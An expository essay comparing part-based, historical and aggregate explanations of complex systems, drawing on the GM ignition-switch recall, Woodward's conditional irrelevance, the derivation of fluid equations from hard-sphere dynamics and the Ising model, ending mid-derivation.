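# Parts, history or aggregate behaviour: where to start in explaining a complex system

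## Three starting points and the terms needed to compare them

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its behaviour is hard to predict from any one of them. Cells, brains, economies and artificial neural networks are the usual examples. Scientists explain such systems in three broadly different ways. A component explanation starts from the parts, their properties and their connections. A historical explanation starts from the process that formed the system, such as evolution, embryonic development or the training of a network. An aggregate model uses a few collective variables, such as pressure or an average failure rate, and leaves out the individual parts. Some disagreements over how to understand a brain or a neural network are about which of these to start with, and they can last for years because people want different things explained.

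### A car that stalls

A car engine that cuts out on the road is a simple case. In February 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million small cars over a faulty ignition switch. According to the Toledo Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014), the switch could slip from "run" to "accessory", which stalled the engine, shut off the power steering and disabled the air bags. GM linked at least 13 deaths to the problem.

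The fault is in one part, a small component called the detent plunger, which holds the key cylinder in position. In these switches it held too weakly. Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs* says that turning the key should take between 15 and 25 newton-centimetres (N-cm) of torque, or twisting force. Most of the original switches that the supplier, Delphi, tested measured below 10. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) lists 9.24 N-cm for a switch from the 2005 model year and 17.57 for a new replacement part. General Motors (2014) also located the defect in the switch, telling the US road-safety regulator that its torque might not meet specification.

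Explaining why the switch was built this way requires its history, because the weak plunger resulted from a trade-off that no measurement of the plunger can reveal. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts what investigators found in the records. In February 2002 a Delphi engineer warned that the torque was as low as 9.5 N-cm, and added that a fix could crack the rotors, wear out the detent early and compromise the electrical functions. Ray DeGiorgio, GM's lead engineer for the switch, replied that he did not want to risk its electrical performance or its production approval. The switch went into production below specification, with his knowledge.

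We cannot work out from the plunger or the 2002 correspondence how many cars will stall this winter. That requires a failure rate, and the recall figure only counts the cars GM called back. Suppose, for illustration, that one recalled car in 10,000 stalls each winter. The forecast is then 260 stalls, give or take about 16 (the square root of 260) if the stalls are independent. A clerk with good warranty records could make that forecast without opening a switch. But the clerk could not say which cars would stall, and the forecast would go wrong once dealers began fitting stronger plungers.

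These answers are compatible. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on levels of explanation, Robertson and Wilson (2024) use a bushfire to illustrate this. "A lightning strike started it" and "a discarded match started it" exclude each other, or very nearly do, but the lightning strike is compatible with "climate change made such fires more likely". Similarly, a weak plunger and a bad fuel pump are rival explanations of a stall, but the weak plunger is compatible with the decision of 2002. One answer can even help people find another. Engineers investigating the stalling cars did not know for over a decade that an out-of-specification switch had been installed in them, and reading the old correspondence would probably have led them to the right part much sooner.

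### Four aims

Three questions about the car, but four things a person might want from the answers, because repair is an aim of its own.

Prediction means correctly saying what will happen, without necessarily explaining why. Explaining a mechanism means showing how the parts produce the behaviour. Explaining an origin means showing how the system came to have those parts in that arrangement. Intervention means knowing what to change to produce a different outcome. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, drew related distinctions in his four questions about why an animal does what it does.

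Success at one of these often doesn't bring success at the others. The philosopher James Woodward remarks in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) that a theory may need different information for prediction than for explanation, and the warranty clerk is an example. An owner who finds by trial and error that the car stops stalling with fewer keys on the ring has an intervention that works but doesn't know the mechanism. GM's engineers had the reverse problem. They later approved a revised switch with a stronger plunger, so they were working on the right part, but Gardner Web reports that most of the revised switches still measured 15 N-cm or less, at or below the bottom of the permitted range.

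Mechanism and intervention are closely related concepts. On Woodward's "interventionist" account of causation, X is a cause of Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. An intervention is a change imposed on X from outside that affects Y only through X. This definition does not depend on size or parts, so a failure rate, a torque and a management decision can all be causes. That makes the account suitable for comparing starting points.

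### Levels, reduction and emergence

People who make such comparisons often talk of levels, but they mean different things by the word. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, defines levels in terms of parts and wholes. A component is at a lower level than a mechanism if it is part of that mechanism and its activity contributes to what the whole does. The plunger is a level below the switch because it helps to hold the key in place. A scratch on the casing is also part of the switch, but it is not at a lower level because it contributes nothing to what the switch does. These levels apply only within a given mechanism. The plunger cannot be ranked above or below a piston because neither contains the other, and for Craver "at the same level" means only "not at different levels".

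*No Levels, No Problems* (2022) treats that thinness as a defect. It argues that an account of levels should supply a plausible test for whether two things are at the same level, and that neuroscientists would do better to talk about composition and scale instead. *Defending Levels* replies to the wider campaign against the word that abolishing it is an over-reaction and that it is enough to make clear which sense is meant. The missing test does little harm to someone taking a machine apart. It matters more to someone deciding which facts to leave out, but part-whole levels were never much use for that.

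Woodward's notion is. In *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* a level is a set of linked phenomena, related by stable generalisations, that is relatively autonomous. Put in terms of variables, a level is a set of variables linked by generalisations that hold largely without information about finer or coarser ones. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, shows with a chemical example how far this can come apart from composition. Nuclei are parts of molecules, and so are electrons. A chemist can ignore nearly everything that goes on inside a nucleus, because its mass and charge carry almost all that matters for how atoms combine. The chemist cannot ignore the electrons. Both are parts, and only the detail of one of them matters. (The vision scientist David Marr used "level" in yet another way, for descriptions of a single system by its task, its algorithm and its hardware.)

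Reduction means deriving the laws of one theory from those of another, usually one about smaller parts. In the philosopher Ernest Nagel's classic account, bridge laws connect the vocabularies of the two theories to make the derivation possible. Knowing that a derivation exists is not enough to explain a phenomenon. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, recalls that Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. He lacked the account that Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer then worked out, which shows what superconductivity depends on.

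Weak emergence is collective behaviour that the parts determine, but that nobody can derive from the parts' rules without simulation or new concepts. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards, though no driver follows a rule about jams. Strong emergence is collective behaviour that the parts and their laws do not determine, even in principle. If it exists, two systems could have identical parts in the same arrangement, with the same laws governing those parts, and still behave differently as wholes.

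### Conditional irrelevance

When may an explanation leave the parts out? Woodward's answer is a relation that he calls conditional irrelevance, or conditional independence. Let E be the outcome to explain. Let L be a set of lower-level variables, usually a great many, and U a much smaller set of upper-level variables. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if all of the following hold:

- L matters to E: some interventions on L change E.
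- U matters to E: some interventions on U change E.
- Once an intervention has fixed the value of U, further interventions on L that are consistent with that value do not change E.

The relation depends on what would happen if someone intervened to change L, so data in which L and E happen to be uncorrelated at each value of U would not establish it.

In a small example based on the ignition switch, four items hang from the key of the weak switch, which needs 9.24 N-cm to leave "run". The rest of the set-up is invented: the items all hang at the same distance from the axis, and a bump in the road makes each gram exert 0.04 N-cm of twist. L is the list of four masses, U is their total, and E is whether the switch slips. The last column of the table shows a different outcome, whether any item is heavy enough (above 100 grams) to tear the thin loop that holds it.

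| Masses of the four items (g) | Total (g) | Twist (N-cm) | Switch slips? | A loop tears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 200 | 8.0 | no | no |
| 90, 50, 50, 50 | 240 | 9.6 | yes | no |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 240 | 9.6 | yes | no |
| 80, 40, 40, 40 | 200 | 8.0 | no | no |
| 170, 10, 10, 10 | 200 | 8.0 | no | yes |

Swapping one 50-gram item for a 90-gram item makes the switch slip, so the individual masses matter. The total matters too, because the switch holds at 200 grams and slips at 240. But if the total stays at 200 grams, the switch holds however the mass is distributed among the four items, so the individual masses affect slipping only through their sum.

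This fails for the loops, because the first and last rings in the table have the same total but only one of them tears a loop. Conditional irrelevance is therefore always relative to an outcome, and we can't say whether the details matter without specifying the outcome.

The relation can also hold to different degrees. Suppose the items hang at slightly different distances from the axis, so that each gram exerts between 0.038 and 0.042 N-cm. L then includes the positions as well as the masses. Whatever the arrangement, the switch holds below a total of 220 grams and slips above 244. Between those totals, the outcome can depend on the arrangement. At 230 grams, the twist is about 9.6 N-cm if nearly all the mass hangs at the far position and about 8.8 if it hangs at the near one. The total is still an excellent guide to slipping for most key rings, but for those in the middle band someone has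 to look at the items.

Woodward treats complete irrelevance as a limiting case and allows several weaker kinds. L may be irrelevant for almost all of its values, or within the range of values likely to occur, or U may account for most but not all of the variation in E. *Autonomy generalised* builds on this and counts a level as partly autonomous when only some lower-level details matter. An aggregate model may also need a few numbers from the lower level. The key-ring rule needs the torque of the switch, so the limit for the simple ring rises from 231 grams to about 439 with the replacement part. Similarly, the equations of fluid flow need a fluid's viscosity but not the positions of its molecules.

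Multiple realization, the more familiar idea, is a much weaker condition than conditional irrelevance. It requires only that different lower-level arrangements can give the same upper-level value, as many different sets of items add up to 230 grams. Conditional irrelevance requires that *all* the arrangements with that value lead to the same outcome, and in the uneven ring at 230 grams they don't. Conditional irrelevance is also compatible with reduction. Anyone can derive the rule about total mass from the masses of the items and still use it without weighing each one.

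The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall has objected that, by interventionist standards, high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished", because they represent fewer of the features on which an outcome depends. Woodward answers that once the upper variables are fixed, the outcome may no longer depend on the missing features, so omitting them does no harm. He claims only that the upper-level explanation is no worse than the one from the parts, and that it has the advantage that people can actually produce it. His answer seems right for the evenly hung key ring. It is weaker where the missing features are only approximately irrelevant, as Woodward acknowledges in the case of psychology. He finds it plausible that facts about neurons bear on many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are fixed, in which case an explanation that mixes the two will be better than a purely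 psychological one. A suitable U may also not exist, since for some outcomes every known way of summarising the parts leaves out something that matters.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. It consists of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The input, such as an image or text converted to numbers, enters at the first layer, and the last layer produces the output. The weights start out mostly random, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs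 are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. For every weight, the training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little, and subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the weight. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the final weights come from repeating it many thousands of times or more, not from anyone setting them by hand.

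Anyone who has the files can therefore use any of the three starting points. The weights and activations are the parts, the sequence of updates is the history, and the average loss over many examples is an aggregate. Two networks can have the same average loss and still answer a particular question differently.

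## Fluids and molecules

Fluids are the standard example of a system that people can predict without following its parts, and researchers who hope for an aggregate theory of brains or neural networks often cite them. A pipe one centimetre wide and a metre long, full of air at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, holds about 2 × 10²¹ molecules. A complete description would list three coordinates and three velocity components for each. If a fan keeps the pressure at one end one pascal (about a hundred-thousandth of an atmosphere) higher than at the other, the average speed of the air is R²Δp/8μL, where R is the radius of the pipe, L its length, Δp the pressure difference and μ the viscosity of air. Viscosity measures how strongly neighbouring layers drag on each other, and it is the only property of air in the formula. With a viscosity of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds, the speed is about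 17 centimetres per second.

### What collisions leave unchanged

A molecule in this air moves at about 470 metres per second and travels an average of about 68 nanometres between collisions. This distance, called the mean free path, is roughly 180 times the molecule's diameter. Each molecule therefore has about seven billion collisions a second, and the outcome of each collision depends on exactly where the two molecules touch. After a few collisions, nobody could work out a molecule's earlier velocity from its current one.

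Collisions leave some totals unchanged. Suppose a ball moving at 400 metres per second strikes an identical ball at rest, and the line between their centres makes an angle of 45 degrees with the first ball's path. Both balls then move off at about 283 metres per second, at right angles to each other. The total momentum along the original path stays the same (400 for one ball before, 200 for each of two after). The sum of the squared speeds, which is proportional to the kinetic energy, also stays the same, at 160,000. But the sum of the fourth powers of the speeds halves. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) state in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* that the only functions of velocity whose total is unchanged by every collision are combinations of a constant, the velocity components and the squared speed. In three dimensions, that makes five conserved quantities: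 mass, three components of momentum, and energy.

In any small region, the molecules' velocities settle into a bell-shaped distribution called a Maxwellian in well under a billionth of a second. The region's density, average velocity and temperature determine this distribution completely. Excess momentum can't disappear this way. Molecules have to carry it elsewhere, moving in random directions about one free path at a time. A random walk with steps of length λ takes about (L/λ)² steps to cover a distance L. The middle of the pipe is half a centimetre from the wall, or about 74,000 free paths, so momentum needs more than five billion collisions to cross that distance, which takes a little under a second.

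This gap in timescales makes the five quantities good aggregate variables. They change billions of times more slowly than the rest of the molecular detail, and over distances far longer than a free path. If their values are held fixed, rearranging the molecules does not change the flow through the pipe, so the molecules' positions and velocities are conditionally irrelevant to it in Woodward's sense.

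### The Navier-Stokes equation

The density of water hardly changes as it flows, and neither does that of air moving much more slowly than sound. For such flows the velocity and pressure obey the incompressible Navier-Stokes equation:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at a point, averaged over a region that is tiny compared with the pipe but still contains a great many molecules. The pressure is p, the density is ρ, and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with its acceleration on the left and the forces on it, per unit of mass, on the right. (Gravity would add another term on the right.)

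- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u·∇)u is the change a parcel undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different. Water entering a narrower stretch of pipe speeds up even when the flow is perfectly steady and ∂u/∂t is zero everywhere.
- −(1/ρ)∇p is the push from high pressure towards low.
- ν∇²u is internal friction. The operator ∇² compares the velocity at a point with the average around it, so this term slows fluid that is faster than its surroundings and speeds up fluid that is slower.
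- ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid enters any small volume as leaves it.

Doubling the speed of a flow doubles the friction term but quadruples (u·∇)u, because velocity appears in it twice. The Reynolds number, speed times width divided by ν, measures how large (u·∇)u is compared with the friction term. It is about 116 for the air in the pipe, low enough for friction to keep the flow smooth. Above about 2,000, flow in a pipe can become turbulent.

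### Maxwell's prediction about viscosity

The equation has the same form for air, water and honey, but the viscosity depends on the fluid's molecules. An engineer can measure the viscosity, but to explain it, someone has to look at the molecules, as James Clerk Maxwell did in *Illustrations of the Dynamical Theory of Gases* (1860).

Imagine two neighbouring layers of gas, the upper one flowing faster. Molecules continually wander across the boundary. Those coming down bring extra forward momentum and speed up the lower layer, while those going up slow the upper one. The drag therefore depends on how much mass is crossing, how fast it moves and how far it has come since its last collision, because a molecule from further away brings a velocity that differs more from the local one. A rough calculation gives

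μ ≈ ⅓ρcλ

where c is the average molecular speed and λ the free path. For air this comes to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds. The measured value is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so a crude average over directions and speeds gets within about 30 per cent.

If the density doubles at the same temperature, twice as many molecules carry momentum across the boundary, but each comes from half as far away, because the free path is inversely proportional to the number of molecules per unit of volume. The two effects cancel, so the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. Maxwell found this surprising, since one would expect thin air to resist motion less than thick air. He and his wife Katherine tested it at home in London in 1865 by measuring how quickly air damped the swing of glass discs hanging from a wire in a sealed vessel. The damping was nearly the same at pressures from about half an inch of mercury up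 to atmospheric pressure, about thirty inches.

If molecules are hard balls, viscosity should grow with the square root of the absolute temperature, but Maxwell's measurements with the same apparatus suggested that it grew in direct proportion to the temperature. He replaced the hard balls in his model with molecules that repel each other at a distance. The cancellation still occurs in the new model, because it requires only a gas thin enough for molecules to collide two at a time. How viscosity changes with temperature depends on how the force between two molecules varies with distance, so that prediction changed.

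### From Newton's laws to Boltzmann's equation

Maxwell's argument explains a number in the fluid equation, but he assumes the rest of the equation. The sixth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list includes the broader task of working out the limiting processes "which lead from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", in the translation quoted in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Gorban, 2018). Hilbert had in mind a derivation by way of an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann had published in 1872.

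The derivation starts from N identical hard spheres of diameter ε in a box of width 1. Each moves in a straight line until it touches another, and then the two bounce like the balls above. The starting positions and velocities are random, and independent of each other except that spheres can't overlap. The next step replaces the list of spheres with a function f(t, x, v), the density of spheres at place x with velocity v. Boltzmann's equation for it is

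∂f/∂t + v·∇f = αQ(f, f)

The term v·∇f accounts for spheres flying from place to place. Q is the number of collisions that knock spheres into velocity v minus the number that knock spheres out of it, and α sets the rate of collisions.

Counting collisions requires the density of pairs of spheres that are about to meet, but f describes only single spheres. The exact equation for f therefore contains the pair density, the equation for the pair density contains the density of triples, and so on. Boltzmann avoided this chain of equations by assuming that two spheres about to collide are statistically independent, so that the pair density is a product of two values of f. This assumption, known as molecular chaos, is plausible if the two have never met. But two spheres that have collided may meet again after bouncing off others, and then their velocities are no longer independent.

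Such recollisions are rare in a thin gas. In the 1950s Harold Grad identified the right way to thin the gas, which is to increase N and shrink ε while keeping α = Nε² constant. With α = 1, there are 10,000 spheres of diameter 0.01, or a million of diameter 0.001. Each sphere collides about as often in both cases, but the spheres fill about 0.5 per cent of the box in the first and 0.05 per cent in the second. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws in this limit. Bodineau and colleagues explain that his result holds only for a small fraction of the average time between two collisions of a sphere.

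It took almost fifty years to get much further in the general case. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, proved that the derivation holds for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They represent each possible history of collisions by a diagram in which a recollision appears as a closed loop. For a loop to occur, a sphere has to hit a target of size ε after its earlier bounces, so loops are improbable. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly, and tangled loops don't each make a history less likely by a separate factor. Much of the proof is an algorithm that cuts the diagrams into small pieces, in an order that lets the improbability of the loops outweigh the number of histories.

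In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that no such derivation could work, since Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time but the entropy in Boltzmann's equation can only increase. Lanford's theorem answers the objection for short times, and the later result extends the answer. The direction of time comes from the starting conditions, because the spheres start out independent and collisions then create correlations too fine to appear in f. Reversing every velocity at a later moment would make the spheres retrace their paths, but they would start from a highly correlated state that the theorem doesn't cover.

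### From Boltzmann's equation to a fluid

In the second stage, the collision rate α grows. The free path shrinks relative to the box, and the velocities in every region come close to a Maxwellian, whose density, average velocity and temperature then obey fluid equations. Mathematicians already understood much of this stage, but they couldn't connect it to the first. A gas with collision rate α behaves over one unit of time like a gas with collision rate 1 over α units, so letting α grow requires a derivation of Boltzmann's equation that holds for longer and longer times. Lanford's derivation held for only a fraction of a collision time.

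Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, combine the two stages. They work in a box where a sphere leaving through one side comes back in through the opposite one. The box made the first stage harder because a group of spheres can go on colliding in it without limit, whereas in open space the group eventually flies apart. From Newton's laws for hard spheres, they derive the incompressible Navier-Stokes equation for a gas close to equilibrium and an equation for small differences in density. They also derive the compressible Euler equations, which describe flow without viscosity. They say that this resolves the part of Hilbert's problem that concerns the route through Boltzmann's theory.

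The theorem concerns a limit, and ordinary air is far outside the range in which it controls the error. It requires the collision rate, α, multiplied by the duration to stay far below the square root of log|log ε|. For a molecule of air in a box one metre wide, that square root is about 1.8, while α is more than three million. This comparison is rough because the condition contains an unspecified constant, but nobody could use the theorem to say how accurately the Navier-Stokes equation describes the air in a room. The theorem also assumes smooth solutions, and Bodineau and colleagues point out that shock waves in a compressible gas violate that assumption.

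### How far the proof reaches

Within weeks, the philosopher of science Shan Gao objected to the claim in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025). He accepts the mathematics but argues that it describes the wrong physical system. In Grad's limit the fraction of space that the spheres occupy goes to zero, and raising the collision rate afterwards does not turn a thin gas into a liquid. He also argues that the derivation is circular, because its first stage fails where the second begins. Frequent collisions at high density produce recollisions, which destroy the independence that Boltzmann's equation relies on.

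Gao is right about liquids, but a gas does not have to become dense to behave as a fluid. Its free path only has to be short compared with the container. The molecules of ordinary air fill less than a thousandth of its volume, yet engineers routinely use the Navier-Stokes equation for air. The charge of circularity also does not apply to the proof, because the collision rate there grows slowly enough, as the spheres shrink, that the gas keeps getting thinner. Gao grants that independence holds in that case.

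Other mathematicians describe the scope much as Gao does, but don't call it a flaw. Real liquids require a direct derivation that doesn't assume low density, which Bodineau and colleagues describe as "far from being understood". Full results of that kind exist only for systems whose particles also receive random kicks. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, treats the long-standing question as solved for a rarefied gas of hard spheres, and notes that going straight from particles to fluid without Boltzmann's equation is mathematically harder.

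The first stage is better established than the second. The *Annals of Mathematics* has accepted the 2024 paper, whereas Bodineau and colleagues still called the 2025 paper a preprint in February 2026. The European Mathematical Society (2026) reported that Yu Deng received a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026. His citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) mentions the derivation of Boltzmann's equation for rarefied gases but not fluid equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng* credits the three authors with solving part of Hilbert's problem.

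Real molecules are not hard spheres, and mathematicians have begun to relax that assumption too, for the first stage. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026) allow spheres that repel each other softly at short range. They also describe a preprint that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which covers some forces that attract as well as repel, in three dimensions, but does not estimate how quickly the gas approaches the limit. According to Bodineau and colleagues, the problem remains open for forces that weaken with distance but never vanish, like those between real molecules.

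### Nagel's account of reduction

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel calls the need for bridge laws the condition of connectability. Newton's laws for spheres don't mention temperature or viscosity, so no derivation from them could end in a statement about either without such links. For a gas they are roughly these:

| Term in the fluid theory | Molecular counterpart |
|---|---|
| Density | Mass of the molecules per unit of volume |
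| Flow velocity | Average velocity of the molecules in a small region |
| Temperature | Average kinetic energy of their motion relative to the flow |
| Viscosity | Rate at which molecules carry momentum between layers |

With the links in place, Nagel's second condition, derivability, requires a deduction. The work of Deng, Hani and Ma comes about as close to one as physics offers. It needs a statistical assumption about how the spheres start, which is not part of Newton's laws, but Nagel allowed for such auxiliary assumptions. His account has more difficulty with the fact that the Navier-Stokes equation follows exactly only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small spheres, so that for any real gas it is an approximation. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner proposed in the 1960s that in such cases one deduces a corrected version of the old theory, close enough to the original to explain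 why the original worked.

Some philosophers have treated reduction and autonomy as opposites. On Jerry Fodor's view, psychology is autonomous if no Nagelian reduction to neurobiology exists. Woodward argues in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* that this is backwards. If every psychological variable were identical to a neurobiological one, the laws of psychology would mirror those of neurobiology exactly, and a psychologist would never need a neurobiologist's help. Fluids are a more realistic example in his favour. An engineer designing pipes can ignore individual molecules both for a dilute gas of hard spheres, where a derivation from molecular behaviour exists, and for water, where none exists.

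### Which came first

Claude-Louis Navier presented the engineer's equation in 1822, and George Gabriel Stokes derived it again in 1845. The historian Olivier Darrigol counts five separate derivations between those dates. People had been using the equation for about 180 years before the 2025 proof. At first scientists did not agree that molecules existed, and for most of that period they did not agree on what molecules were like. So scientists can find, test and build on an aggregate law without being able to derive it from the parts.

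Fluids are an unusually favourable case for starting with the aggregate, because density, velocity and pressure are easy to measure and experiments are easy to repeat. The success of fluid mechanics therefore doesn't show that one should always start there, or that a cell or an economy has equally good variables. Fluid mechanics also didn't develop only from the aggregate. Navier started from molecules, with forces between them that no physicist would accept today, while Stokes started from assumptions about friction in a continuous substance, and both arrived at the same equation. Molecular reasoning later led Maxwell to look for the odd behaviour of viscosity in thin gases, which nobody had thought to test.

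### Fluids made of artificial particles

Navier derived the right equation from a wrong model of molecules, which raises the question of which molecular facts the equation depends on. Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau gave part of the answer in *Lattice-Gas Automata for the Navier-Stokes Equation* (1986), using particles far simpler than any molecule. The particles move on a triangular grid, where every point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves one step in its current direction, so all particles have the same speed. No two particles at the same point may be moving in the same direction. When two meet head-on, they leave along one of the other two lines through the point, chosen at random. When three meet at equal angles, they go back the way they came. In every other case, particles pass straight through each other.

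These collisions conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Conservation of energy is not a separate constraint, because every particle has the same speed. Averaged over large blocks of the grid, the flow obeys the two-dimensional incompressible Navier-Stokes equation if it is slow compared with the particles. Because the grid is at rest, the term (u·∇)u is multiplied by a factor that depends on density, but rescaling time and viscosity absorbs this factor.

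The equation depends on conservation of mass and momentum, on a grid with enough symmetry, and on collisions that scramble everything else. An earlier model by Jean Hardy, Olivier de Pazzis and Pomeau conserved the same quantities on a square grid, but its large-scale flow depended on direction. This happened because the transport of momentum involves a sum over the grid's directions in which each direction enters four times. On the triangular grid, the fourth powers of the cosines of the angles between the grid's directions and any chosen line add up to 2.25. On the square grid they add up to 2 for a line along the grid and 1 for a diagonal, so the grid still affects the flow however large the blocks are.

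This kind of agreement between systems made of different parts is called universality, and it limits what we can infer about the parts from their aggregate behaviour. We cannot tell from the fact that a flow obeys the Navier-Stokes equation whether the fluid consists of nitrogen or of markers hopping on a grid. The value of the viscosity is more informative. Maxwell had used it to calculate the free path of air molecules, and in 1865 Loschmidt combined that result with the density of liquids to estimate that a molecule of air is about a nanometre across, roughly three times the true size.

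### Pipes that are too narrow

The argument from slow variables depends on the free path being short compared with the width of the channel, so the equation should fail when it is not. The usual measure is the Knudsen number, which is the free path divided by the channel's width. For air in the one-centimetre pipe, it is 68 nanometres divided by 10 million nanometres, or about 0.000007. In a channel 100 nanometres wide, about the size of the gaps in some microscopic devices, it is 0.68.

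The Navier-Stokes equation works unmodified when the Knudsen number, the mean free path divided by the channel width, is below about 0.01. Up to about 0.1 it still works if the engineer lets the gas slip along the walls. At 0.68 a molecule hits a wall nearly as often as it hits another molecule, the velocities don't have time to settle into a Maxwellian distribution, and several times more air gets through the channel than the equation predicts. Density, average velocity and temperature no longer determine what the gas will do. Boltzmann's equation still applies because it describes the whole distribution of velocities. This description, between that of a fluid and that of individual molecules, is detailed enough to explain the flow.

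Whether the Navier-Stokes equation holds depends on how far molecules travel between collisions as well as on the width of the channel. Water flows through the same 100-nanometre channel almost exactly as the equation predicts, because its molecules are only about 0.3 nanometres apart and interact constantly. For air, the equation can fail in a pipe of any width. Pumping the one-centimetre pipe down to a hundred-thousandth of an atmosphere makes the free path 100,000 times longer, which brings the Knudsen number back to 0.68. Maxwell's rule about viscosity also fails there, since a molecule can't bring momentum from further away than the wall.

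Even when the free path is short, some aggregate predictions can fail. Woodward's example is specific heat, the energy it takes to warm a gas by one degree. The classical theory of dilute gases explains a lot, but it gets specific heats wrong because how a molecule stores energy in rotation and vibration depends on quantum mechanics.

### Molecular noise in a turbulent flow

Turbulence is a harder test, because the molecules may still matter even when the free path is tiny compared with every eddy in the flow. Their random thermal motion makes the average velocity in any small region fluctuate slightly. Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz showed how to add these fluctuations to the Navier-Stokes equation as a weak random force. Viscosity damps them in a smooth flow, such as the air in the one-centimetre pipe, but they can grow in a turbulent flow.

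How long they take to grow is the crucial point. In many chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially, so making the initial error ten times smaller always buys the same additional period of successful prediction. With a small enough error, a forecaster could see as far ahead as desired. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that turbulence may be worse. In the standard theory of turbulence, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large turns over in 0.63 of the time. Suppose that a disturbance needs one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. The total time it takes to reach the largest eddies, in units of their turnover time, is then at most

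1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … ≈ 2.7

However small the first disturbed eddy is, the disturbance reaches the largest eddies within 2.7 times their turnover time. If they turn over in ten seconds, this takes less than half a minute.

Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether thermal noise alone can set this off. They used a shell model, a drastic simplification in which a few variables stand for all the eddies in each range of sizes, and each range interacts only with those close to it in size. They ran it repeatedly from the same starting state with different random noise. Within a few turnover times of the largest eddies, the runs differed at every scale. But at high Reynolds numbers, the probabilities of different outcomes at a given time approached a fixed form that did not depend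 on the details of the noise.

A shell model has no geometry, and its behaviour is only suggestive of real turbulence. The paper presents its conclusion about real fluids as conditional on someone confirming it for the Navier-Stokes equation. If it is right, whether molecules matter in a turbulent flow depends on what one is trying to predict. The velocity at a particular spot a minute from now depends on them, but the average drag on a turbulent pipe does not, nor does the share of the time that the wind at that spot exceeds some speed. Measuring the density, velocity and temperature everywhere as precisely as the aggregate description allows would not remove the velocity's dependence on molecules. Even the strength of the molecular noise is set by aggregate properties, the fluid's temperature and viscosity. Only the particular sequence of kicks depends on individual molecules, and predicting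 it would require tracking all of them.

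## Magnets and cellular automata: systems whose rules are fully known

Mathematicians needed more than a century to get from colliding spheres to the equations of a thin gas, and they still can't do it for real molecules. Model magnets and cellular automata avoid that problem because people invented them. Their parts and rules fit in a few lines, so missing information about the parts can't be why someone fails to understand them. But we still can't see from the rules what a million parts will do together, whether we can find that out faster than by working through the rules step by step, or why systems with different rules behave alike.

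### The Ising model

The Ising model is a simplified magnet that the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising studied. Each site of a regular lattice holds a spin, which points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. In thermal equilibrium the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the spin at site i, the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs, and K is the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature. A large K therefore means a cold magnet. In a row of three spins with K = 1, up-up-up is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as up-down-up.

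That is the whole model. Physicists mainly want to know whether spins far apart point the same way. If they do, most spins in the lattice align and it is a magnet, although nothing in the formula favours up over down. In principle one could list every arrangement with its probability, but even a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 spins has about 10³⁰¹ arrangements, far too many to list.

### Removing every second spin

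Renormalisation avoids the list by repeatedly replacing a model with a coarser one that has the same large-scale behaviour. For a single row of spins, each step is simple enough to do by hand.

Take three neighbours, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The middle spin affects the probability only through the factor exp(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)). To remove it, add up this factor for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. The sum is 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ. If the outer spins were coupled directly with strength K′, the corresponding factors would be exp(K′) and exp(−K′). The two descriptions match if the ratios are equal, so exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as

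tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

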